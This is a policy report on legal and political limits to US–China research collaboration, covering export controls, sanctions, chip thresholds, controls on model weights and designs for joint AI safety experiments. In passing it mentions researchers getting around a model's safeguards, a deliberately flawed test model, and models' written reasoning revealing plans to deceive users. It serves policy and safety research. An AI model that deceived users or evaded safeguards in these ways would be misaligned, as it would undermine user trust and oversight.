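Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, had the Wolf Amendment added to the 2011 budget, and Congress has kept renewing it in spending laws. It bars the space agency NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress can authorise an exception, or the agency can certify, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of leaking sensitive technology. Even a study of moon rocks needs this clearance. In 2013 NASA officials went beyond the law and turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant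 planets. They reversed the decision after Wolf pointed out that the ban covered only bilateral meetings. Because the White House office also helps to run the science agreement, the amendment can affect work unrelated to space.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, put individual researchers at risk of prosecution. Its purpose was to stop economic espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funders. These charges concerned disclosure, so a scientist whose results were all public could still face prison. Some of the cases collapsed, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative a month later, acknowledging that it had created a perception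 of bias.

In May 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped approving grants that share money with foreign collaborators until it had a new system for tracking the payments. The limits still allow an American and a Chinese team to work together, but each has to find its own money. This would hardly have affected CERC, but it is a serious obstacle for a study in which an American grant pays for clinics or laboratory staff abroad.

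China overtook Britain in 2015 as the most common source of co-authors for American researchers, according to CSIS. Since 2018 the number of joint US–China papers has fallen, while Chinese collaboration with the European Union has kept growing, which suggests that Chinese scientists had not simply lost interest in working abroad. This comparison does not show how much of the decline was due to the China Initiative, the trade war or general distrust, and the pandemic also cut contacts sharply.

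Ruixue Jia and colleagues used a stronger design in a 2024 article in the journal PNAS. They examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with Chinese co-authors with those who had worked with other foreigners. After NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others, especially when the study weighted papers by their impact. Both groups worked internationally and lived through the pandemic, so neither fact easily explains the gap. However, the study measures the scientists' total output, not just their joint papers, and it cannot separate the effects of NIH's investigations from those of the prosecutions that began the same year.

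### Whether China gained more

Critics of joint research explain these measures by saying that China was getting the better of the deal. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the science agreement, which China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. Some American companies complained that CERC had helped Chinese makers of electric vehicles. Student exchange was lopsided too, with about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 and 469 American students in China. Mark Cohen, who supports the science agreement, also writes on China IPR that it has probably benefited China more.

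The patent figure is the critics' most concrete evidence, but it is difficult to interpret. It does not show what the patents were worth, or whether Americans had contributed to the inventions or had not bothered to file. *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, a preliminary study, used citations by later patents as a rough measure of influence. It found that joint US–China patents were cited more often than purely Chinese ones but less often than purely American ones. That fits the view that Chinese inventors had more to learn, though Americans may have wanted something else from the partnership, such as a cheaper place to build prototypes.

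Hecker supports joint projects, but his account raises a more troubling point for their supporters. He argues that Chinese weapons scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people and organised research. China later rebuilt its own weapons academy along similar lines. No export control could have stopped that, because the visitors learned it from ordinary conversations and open laboratories.

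Supporters reply that the United States gained what it could not have got alone. Pan writes in the Foreign Service Journal that American visitors to China's test site learned about its geology and the depth of its tunnels, which later made estimates of the power of Chinese weapons more precise. Pan also points to the AP1000, a reactor that the American company Westinghouse could not sell elsewhere until China agreed to build it. Lessons from building it in China were then used at the one American plant that has the reactor. CSIS adds that China is now a scientific peer, so learning goes in both directions.

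China probably did gain more technical knowledge, because it started far behind, but that does not mean the United States lost by taking part. Better protection of Chinese nuclear material was worth having, even though the Chinese learned most of the techniques. The critics' argument is stronger where the gain was commercial, since a Chinese carmaker's advantage can come directly at an American carmaker's expense.

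### What the lasting projects had in common

| Project | What the partners shared | Who owned the results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folic acid study | Pregnancy records | Nobody, as the partners published them | Completed |
| Influenza surveillance | Virus samples and data | No joint product | Lasted for years, but China reportedly withheld strains |
| Clean Energy Research Center | Test data, but few existing inventions | The inventors, under plans agreed in advance | Ran for ten years |
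| Nuclear weapons laboratory exchanges | Ways to guard and count nuclear material | No joint product | Stopped in 1999 |

Projects did best when they published their results, gave each side data it could not collect alone, and created no product whose ownership could be disputed. Publication removes most of the reason to steal. Needing each other's data gives both governments a reason to continue a project through a bad year in relations. Separate funding helps more narrowly, by protecting a project from rules such as NIH's and sparing officials from having to explain why taxpayers are supporting a rival's laboratory.

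The nuclear exchanges are a counterexample. They had separate funding and no product to sell, and each side got something it wanted, yet they collapsed within two years of the first joint projects. The choice of partner seems to have been the problem. When the Americans took up the same subject again with a civilian institute, the work lasted for years. This comparison is the most informative in the record because the topic barely changed, although the political mood had also improved by 2005 and may have helped. CERC is an exception of the opposite kind. It lasted ten years even though it centred on products, partly because companies kept their most valuable inventions out.

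For AI safety, this suggests choosing a partner without military ties before deciding on the exact topic. That may be harder than it was in nuclear research. China had already separated much of its civilian nuclear work from its weapons programme, but an AI laboratory may supply the same model to hospitals and the army.

Four projects are too few to establish a rule. They are well known because they either succeeded or caused a scandal, while dozens of lesser-known agreements on crops or measurement standards may have lasted or lapsed for different reasons. The helpful features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The folic acid campaign was over by 1995, before the worst disputes began, so it never had to survive them. US–Soviet work on nuclear verification would add cases, but from a different rivalry. A better test would start from a full list of projects under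 the science agreement, including the forgotten ones, but the government's auditors have only now been asked to compile one.

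## What researchers may exchange under export law

Two university teams that intend to publish everything can do most AI safety research together without an American export licence, even if one university is on the Entity List. Companies that want to share unpublished methods and scientists who have let a sponsor decide what they publish have much less freedom. China's rules are less settled. Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026 and does not appear to have issued the final list.

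### Four questions in American law

BIS's main rules are the Export Administration Regulations. A researcher can work out whether an exchange needs a licence by answering four questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item at all?
2. Is it on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and know-how?
3. Who will receive it?
4. What will the recipient use it for?

The Entity List restricts only items that the export regulations cover, so the first step is to determine whether an item is covered. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American parts or know-how. They exclude several kinds of information, and two of these exemptions matter most to scientists.

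Section 734.7 exempts published information, meaning software or know-how that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. Examples include material from a library, an open conference or a public website. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript, data set or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, organisers of open conferences or scientists doing fundamental research, as long as the authors intend to make it public if it is accepted. The exemption does not cover some encryption software.

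Section 734.8 exempts the results of fundamental research. The work must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be the kind researchers ordinarily publish, and the team must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that research can qualify even if no journal accepts the paper.

This second exemption covers a project's results but not the material its members bring to it. If a company lends a team its confidential source code, the code remains subject to the regulations even if the team will publish every result. For AI safety research, which often needs companies' models, this is probably the most important limit in the regulations.

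The regulations also control information only if it meets their definition of "technology", which is roughly what someone needs to know to develop, make or use a product. A general conversation about the risks of AI does not meet that definition, and a table of test scores on its own probably doesn't either.

Most safety know-how that gets past the first question is probably not on the Commerce Control List. Unlisted items can normally go to China without a licence unless the recipient or use is restricted. But the list includes advanced chips and some software for breaking into computers, so a method for testing how well a model can hack needs closer review than one for testing whether it flatters users.

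For most of the Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the licence requirement applies to every item the regulations cover, however harmless. When Huawei joined the list in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American association with members worldwide, warned that a listed organisation could not order a coffee mug from the United States. IEEE explained that such an organisation could still subscribe to its journals because they are published.

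Ownership may soon matter too. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign organisation in which listed ones hold at least 50%. It suspended this rule for a year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The official online text still included the 50% wording in August 2026, so readers can easily miss the suspension. If the rule returns, an American university will have to find out who owns a Chinese partner company before sending it anything unpublished that the exemptions don't cover. Joint work intended for publication would stay exempt.

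China has likewise suspended its April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the suspension will continue for two more months from 10 November, though exporters must still apply for licences. Both countries' suspensions expire at about the same time as the tariff truce, so trade negotiators will probably decide what happens to them.

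Controls based on use cover help as well as goods and files. BIS restricts what American citizens, residents and companies may do, wherever they are, to support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles and certain kinds of military intelligence work. These limits apply to the help itself, so an American who advised a Chinese military intelligence unit on testing its models could break the law even if the advice relied only on published papers.

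### How financial sanctions differ

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) separately runs financial sanctions, which apply to particular people and organisations, whereas export controls apply to items. Americans may not do business with anyone on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) or provide them with services, and a service can be illegal even if it involves only public information.

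Co-authorship that export law allows may still be illegal under sanctions law. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. OFAC said that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed. But substantially rewriting a paper for a sanctioned party, or writing one with them, could still be a prohibited service, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

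The Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list affects fewer Chinese scientists than the export rules do. The US government often uses the list against militants and drug traffickers, Baptista reported for Reuters, while its trade blacklists name hundreds of Chinese companies and universities. A careful researcher still has to check both the SDN list and the trade blacklists.

### Five exchanges under the American rules

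If an American university puts a set of test problems on its website for anyone to download, the set is published. The university need not go past the first question, and even Huawei's researchers may use the set. Test makers often keep some problems back so that developers cannot train their models on them. These hidden problems are not published, and if the university never means to release them, it has to answer the other three questions before sending them to a Chinese laboratory. The same applies to problems on a website that admits only approved users.

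If a scientist in Boston emails an unpublished draft to a co-author in Shanghai and they intend to publish it, the draft counts as published and the export regulations do not cover it. If an engineer at an AI company emails the same method without planning to publish it, the regulations do cover it. The engineer may still not need a licence if the method is not on the Commerce Control List and the recipient is not on the Entity List, but would need one to send it to a company on the Entity List.

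Export regulations could treat two identical emails differently if one sender intends to publish the method and the other does not. Researchers can therefore record their intention to publish at the start, or post the method online and email the link. If an author later decides to keep the method secret, it becomes subject to the regulations again.

Releasing controlled know-how or source code to a Chinese visitor in an American laboratory is a deemed export. A laboratory can do this by telling the visitor about it, writing it down for them, or letting them inspect something that reveals it, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Giving the visitor a password to controlled files also counts. Letting them walk past a rack of chips normally doesn't, because nobody can learn a chip's design by looking at its case. The rule does not apply to Chinese citizens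 who are permanent residents of the United States.

If a team will publish its results, a visitor from China can join the project and see those results at any stage. The laboratory needs a licence to share know-how with the visitor only if it would need one to send that know-how to China. A computer science department that also does confidential chip research for a company has to keep the visitor away from that work. It should be even more careful if a listed university employs the visitor, since sharing know-how with the visitor may count as sharing it with the university.

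American researchers can write a joint paper with a university on the Entity List. The co-authors can exchange drafts, data and code that they intend to publish, because the export regulations don't cover such material. The American side would need a licence to send a computer or a company's private code. It should also check that the university is not on the SDN list and that the work does not support military intelligence.

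Funding rules are a more likely obstacle than export law. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, used to decide case by case whether to allow work with restricted institutions. It is now moving to a full ban on work with these institutions and their employees, as Quaggin (2026) reported in July in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. A professor could therefore lose a foundation grant over a paper that export law allows.

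Joint research does not count as fundamental research, and so loses the exemption, if a sponsor has a general veto over publication, because the researchers are then not free to publish. Suppose an AI company pays an American and a Chinese university to look for ways to make its model misbehave. The exemption still applies if the company only reads the paper first to make sure it does not reveal confidential information the company supplied, or asks for a short delay to protect a patent. If the company had a general veto, the researchers might still need no licence, but they would have to answer the remaining questions for everything they sent. They would almost certainly need a licence if the Chinese university were listed.

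This is awkward for AI safety, where responsible researchers sometimes want to withhold results. A team that finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards may agree not to disclose it until the developer has fixed it. If a contract obliges the team to wait, the findings probably lose the exemption until the obligation ends. The regulations do allow voluntary review by the US government, after which the team can publish in line with the review and keep the exemption. An American agency could therefore check joint papers for dangerous details. The rules have no similar provision for review by the Chinese government, which a Chinese partner might well have to accept.

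### IEEE and NeurIPS went further than the law

The written rules allow a fairly wide range of open research, but institutions don't always permit everything the rules allow. The best-documented case began on 16 May 2019, when BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Six days later, IEEE told its members that people from those companies could no longer review papers before acceptance or take part in private technical discussions. They could still attend open conferences, submit papers, and review papers after acceptance, although most review is finished by then.

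Chinese scientists protested strongly. On 2 June, IEEE (2019) replaced the statement and let Huawei employees resume reviewing and editing, but still gave no assurance about private conversations. The US government had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*.

BIS had not changed the law in those 11 days. Since 2016, the regulations had treated a manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers, including foreign ones, as published. Moura (2019) explained in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from possible penalties while also asking the government what the rules meant. That was understandable, because violations can bring prison sentences, but a large organisation with its own lawyers had restricted its reviewers unnecessarily.

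Something similar happened over financial sanctions in 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook that linked to a US government database of sanctioned organisations and implied that none of them could take part. The database included Chinese AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Treasury's measure against those two companies only stops Americans from trading in their securities and does not restrict reviewing or publishing papers.

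Two days later the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS, and the conference organisers reversed their policy the same day. In a notice on the page for *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), they admitted that the database covered far more than the law required them to exclude, and they blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers.

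NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them. It may still be stricter than necessary, because it describes peer review for an SDN as strictly prohibited. OFAC's 2004 position on ordinary peer review was less strict, although it concerned embargoed countries rather than SDNs. The policy also places OFAC in the wrong government department, which raises doubts about how carefully its legal content was checked.

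Two cases cannot show how common such overreaction is. Both became known because a large institution announced a policy and thousands of scientists could object. A professor who quietly drops a Chinese co-author on a lawyer's advice does not provoke a boycott, so there are probably many more unreported cases. One encouraging sign is that both institutions reversed their policies after finding within days that the law allowed what they had stopped.

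A joint AI safety project could avoid much of this by first asking BIS for an advisory opinion on whether the regulations cover a planned exchange. Universities could then cite a favourable opinion when their own lawyers hesitate over a similar project. The opinion would not settle sanctions questions, which belong to OFAC, or bind the National Science Foundation.

### China's data law

A Chinese partner also has to comply with Chinese law. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, ranks data by the harm a leak could do to the country. An organisation generally has to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. The law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without permission.

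The term "important data" is vague, and for several years researchers could not easily tell whether it covered their data. Chinese regulators relaxed the rules in March 2024. Organisations may now treat their data as ordinary unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. Data from academic cooperation can leave China without an assessment if it contains no important data or personal information.

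How easily researchers can share AI safety data depends heavily on the kind of data. A Chinese university can probably send an American partner an open-weight model's scores on a published test. Records of what users typed into a Chinese chatbot are much harder to share because they contain personal information, and a company may not want to find out whether the authorities also consider them important data.

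### China's draft controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The public could comment until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) called the proposal Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security.

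The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that most AI technology would remain free to export. Exporters would get automatic licences, almost as soon as they apply, for open-source releases of AI technology, joint research that uses resources abroad, and work on international standards. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps or programming interfaces without an export licence, but installing such a model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export.

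The Chinese exemption is narrower than the American one. American law exempts research that its authors intend to publish, while the Chinese draft rules exempt only technology that is already public. A researcher in Boston could freely send a draft paper about a restricted technology to a co-author in Shanghai, but the co-author might need a licence to reply. The licence would probably be automatic if officials accept that an ordinary joint paper counts as joint research using resources abroad, but the public explanation of the draft rules does not make clear whether it does.

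The other exchanges would change less. A published test set can leave either China or the United States freely. If an American visitor learned about a restricted technology in Beijing and took notes home, that would probably count as an export, since the spokesperson's test is whether the technology moves from inside China to outside. China has no equivalent of the American Entity List for universities that co-author papers. A sponsor's veto matters only because it keeps results out of the public domain.

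One part of the plan already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring a listed technology to foreign owners or licensing it for use abroad, even if the deal was already under way. They must name the recipient and describe the technology and its purpose. The ministry has said in published answers that it wants to learn how much demand exists for such exports and guard against risks in the meantime. Emailing a method to a co-author is not obviously a transfer or licence of this kind, but after the IEEE case Chinese universities might well tell their staff to register anyway or not to send such emails.

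Research on hacking would face the tightest limits. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence for AI technology that helps find security flaws in software. American controls also restrict some of this technology. Both governments worry about AI-assisted hacking, but a joint team could more easily publish a general method for measuring the danger than exchange the tools that demonstrate it.

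Standards work is much easier because American regulations exempt information released for certain standards activities, and the Chinese draft would give such work automatic licences. Scientists who want to agree on how to run and report a safety test could therefore do so in an international standards body.

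## How limits on chips and models constrain joint experiments

Most joint safety experiments need so few chips that American limits on computing power do not stop them. A project that depends on sending new American chips to China is much harder, because each shipment needs a licence that officials may refuse. No general American rule now controls the models themselves, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could cut foreigners off from a particular model within hours. American companies have also closed their models to many Chinese users for their own reasons.

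### How BIS measures a chip

BIS bases its chip controls on total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at full speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip running an AI model spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillion of these combined steps the chip can do each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so the formula also multiplies by bit length to make the scores comparable. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score is used.

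Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 495 trillion of these steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has more and faster memory but does arithmetic at the same speed, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

TPP measures speed rather than total work. Ten chips have the same TPP whether a team runs them for a day or a year, so researchers who are short of chips can often run an experiment for longer instead.

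### Sending chips to China

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), it now decides case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for chips above either limit, such as Nvidia's B200.

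Even to sell an H200 to China, the exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it sends to China may not exceed half that of the same product sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made abroad have to enter the United States first, at a 25% tariff, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026).

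BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. That suggests bulk sales to large companies rather than a professor's order for a single server. A joint project should therefore plan to use chips the Chinese partner already has, including Chinese-made ones.

One licence condition could stop the two teams from sharing a model even after the chips have arrived. If a Chinese cloud company rents out licensed chips, neither it nor its customers may share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Suppose a Chinese university rents such chips to train a small model with a deliberate flaw, so that both teams can test whether their methods find it. Read literally, the condition would stop the university from sending the weights to its American partner, and perhaps from posting them online. The text makes no exception for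 American universities, though BIS would have little reason to object to one receiving the weights. The simplest solution is to train the model in the United States.

### Renting chips in other countries

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act to close this gap. The first stalled in the Senate, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May, and the second was still pending in June.

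The Trump administration then acted without waiting for Congress. On 16 November, BIS issued a rule, effective 19 November, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

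BIS tied the requirement to the supply of chips, so it did not have to call the rental itself an export. But the rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Nvidia had already started to limit this business itself. A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota.

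### How much computing a safety experiment needs

The threshold of 12,000,000 allows about 760 H100s, which score 15,800 each, or about 330 B200s, so the number of chips allowed falls as chips improve.

A model's size largely determines how many chips an experiment needs. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, fits on two such servers. A team can therefore test almost any open-weight model, or study its internal workings, with 16 chips, which have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold.

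Training takes more computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A research model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would therefore need about 4 × 10²² operations. Running at a realistic 40% of full speed, 64 H100s would finish in about three weeks while using 8% of the threshold.

At the same rate, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, roughly what it took to train the largest models of 2025. The threshold thus falls in a wide gap between what safety researchers usually need and what a company needs to build a leading model. This fits the rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of making it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". SI is the administration's term for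 AI.

Some safety research needs more computing power. To study how dangerous behaviour emerges as models grow, a team would have to train a series of increasingly large models, and the largest might need thousands of chips. American and Chinese researchers would find it very hard to train such a series together on rented computers abroad.

### Why a small project could still be affected

The threshold applies to a data centre's total service to Chinese-headquartered companies, not to each customer. Suppose an American and a Chinese university rent 16 chips in a Malaysian data centre that also rents 2,000 to a large Chinese internet company. The data centre needs a licence because of the larger customer, and if it doesn't get one, the universities may lose access to their chips along with its other customers. Splitting the work between sites doesn't necessarily help, because BIS adds up the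 chips in data centres that are networked to work as one.

Whether a university counts is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster describes the customers as "companies", while Wiley uses the broader word "entity". A cautious data centre operator will probably count a Chinese university until BIS says otherwise.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass them on. The 12,000,000 threshold doesn't apply to these shipments, so a laboratory in Singapore that offered to host a joint project as a neutral party might need a licence for even one new server. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Renting from an American cloud company in Singapore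 would therefore be easier than equipping a local university, at least while the project stays below the threshold.

A university cluster inside the United States would be even simpler to use. The rule covers chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so it probably doesn't apply to chips that stay in the country, even if a Chinese researcher logs in from Shanghai. The university would still have to check the researcher's employer and funders.

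Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, but mentions no exemption for research. Universities can ask for one until the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. They could also raise it in the AI Dialogue, where Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side. His department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

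### Controls on model weights

The United States came close to a general control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send almost any country the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for China. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was about double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time.

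The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best open one. BIS was trying not to restrict what anyone could already download. A company that trained an open model further and kept the result secret would have needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. An ordinary safety experiment, in which researchers adjust an open model with a few thousand examples, would have used a tiny fraction of that.

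These controls never had practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted data centres abroad.

Export controls can still apply to sharing closed weights with a Chinese partner. Unpublished weights may count as software or know-how under the export regulations, and sending them to an organisation on the Entity List would then need a licence. BIS can also impose a new requirement on a single company without writing a general rule.

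### The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

BIS can require a company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

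The government was worried about hacking. Mythos 5 could find unknown security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Fable 5 was a version of it with safeguards for public use, but an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

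The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government withdrew the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

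The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep items from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the worry about foreign intelligence services reasonable but found no precedent for restricting every foreigner on that basis. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had for years advised companies that using software remotely was not an export as long as the user received no code or controlled know-how. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to give BIS clear authority over remote access, which suggests that many in Congress doubt BIS already has that authority.

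Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers. No court appears to have decided whether the letter was lawful, and its withdrawal may have left judges with little to rule on. The government could therefore issue a similar letter again.

During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reported. That might make it easier to cut off only foreigners next time. In June, an American researcher and a Chinese colleague would both have lost access to the model. Another such letter might lock out only the Chinese colleague.

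### Accusations of training on a model's answers

American companies have their own reason to keep Chinese users away, which is to prevent distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This does not copy the weights, but it can let the developer gain some of the rival's abilities much more cheaply than by developing them from scratch.

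In January 2025 OpenAI said it had found signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because the evidence is in the companies' private records. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Even so, the White House took up the complaint in the Kratsios memo on "industrial-scale" copying.

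Companies also had reasons besides distillation to restrict access. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting their software to its models. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. It cited the risk of distillation, but also worried that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the authorities.

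Companies also show less of how their models reach an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text helps anyone trying to imitate them. OpenAI has hidden the full text from ordinary users since 2024, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. This also hinders safety researchers, because a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is planning to deceive its user.

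A safety test can resemble distillation because both involve sending a model large numbers of automated questions, but a test needs far fewer. A test with 1,000 problems, each repeated ten times, produces 10,000 answers, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic says the three companies collected. A company could let a named Chinese team ask a limited number of questions and lose little. As long as the government does not apply export controls to remote use, the company would mainly have to make an exception to its own terms of use, which is easier than getting a licence.

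### Four designs for a joint experiment

| Design | What crosses the border | What it permits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The private model itself | Any experiment, including altering the model | The owner's control, permanently |
| Supervised remote access | Questions and answers | Tests of a private model | The visiting team's independence from the host |
| Open-weight model | Results, and a model that is already public | Any experiment, by both teams | Direct evidence about private models |
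| Parallel runs at home | A test procedure and results | Tests of both countries' best private models | A direct check on the partner's results |

Sharing model weights would be the best option for science but is the least realistic. Both teams could look inside the model, retrain it and repeat each other's work exactly. But the company that owns the model could never take the weights back, and a partner could remove the model's safeguards. China's draft controls on AI exports could also require a licence for weights sent from China to the United States. Sharing makes sense for small models that researchers build for the purpose, and they might as well publish those.

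Under supervised remote access, a company or university keeps the model on its own computers and runs the partner's tests. A supervisor can read the questions, limit their number and stop anything that looks like distillation. The host can also run the partner's code on the model's internal workings and send back only a summary. China's draft rules would not require an export licence for this, so each country could in principle host the other's tests.

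The visiting team has to trust the host a good deal, because it can't easily tell whether the host has changed the model between runs, and the host sees all the test questions and could train on them. The American government could also end access as suddenly as it did in June. A team can limit the damage by saving every answer as it arrives and by getting the host to promise in writing to keep the same version available until the work is finished, though neither step would protect an experiment that has only just begun.

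With an open-weight model, each team downloads the same files and works on its own computers, so neither has to send the other any chips. The teams can confirm that their copies match by comparing a hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anything in them does. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, which can change individual answers, so the teams should compare averages over many runs. If they publish everything, they will normally not need an American export licence.

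Results from open-weight models may not apply to private models, because a company may train its model differently or add safeguards outside it, such as a second model that blocks dangerous requests. Open-weight experiments are therefore better for testing whether a research method works than for measuring how dangerous a particular company's product is.

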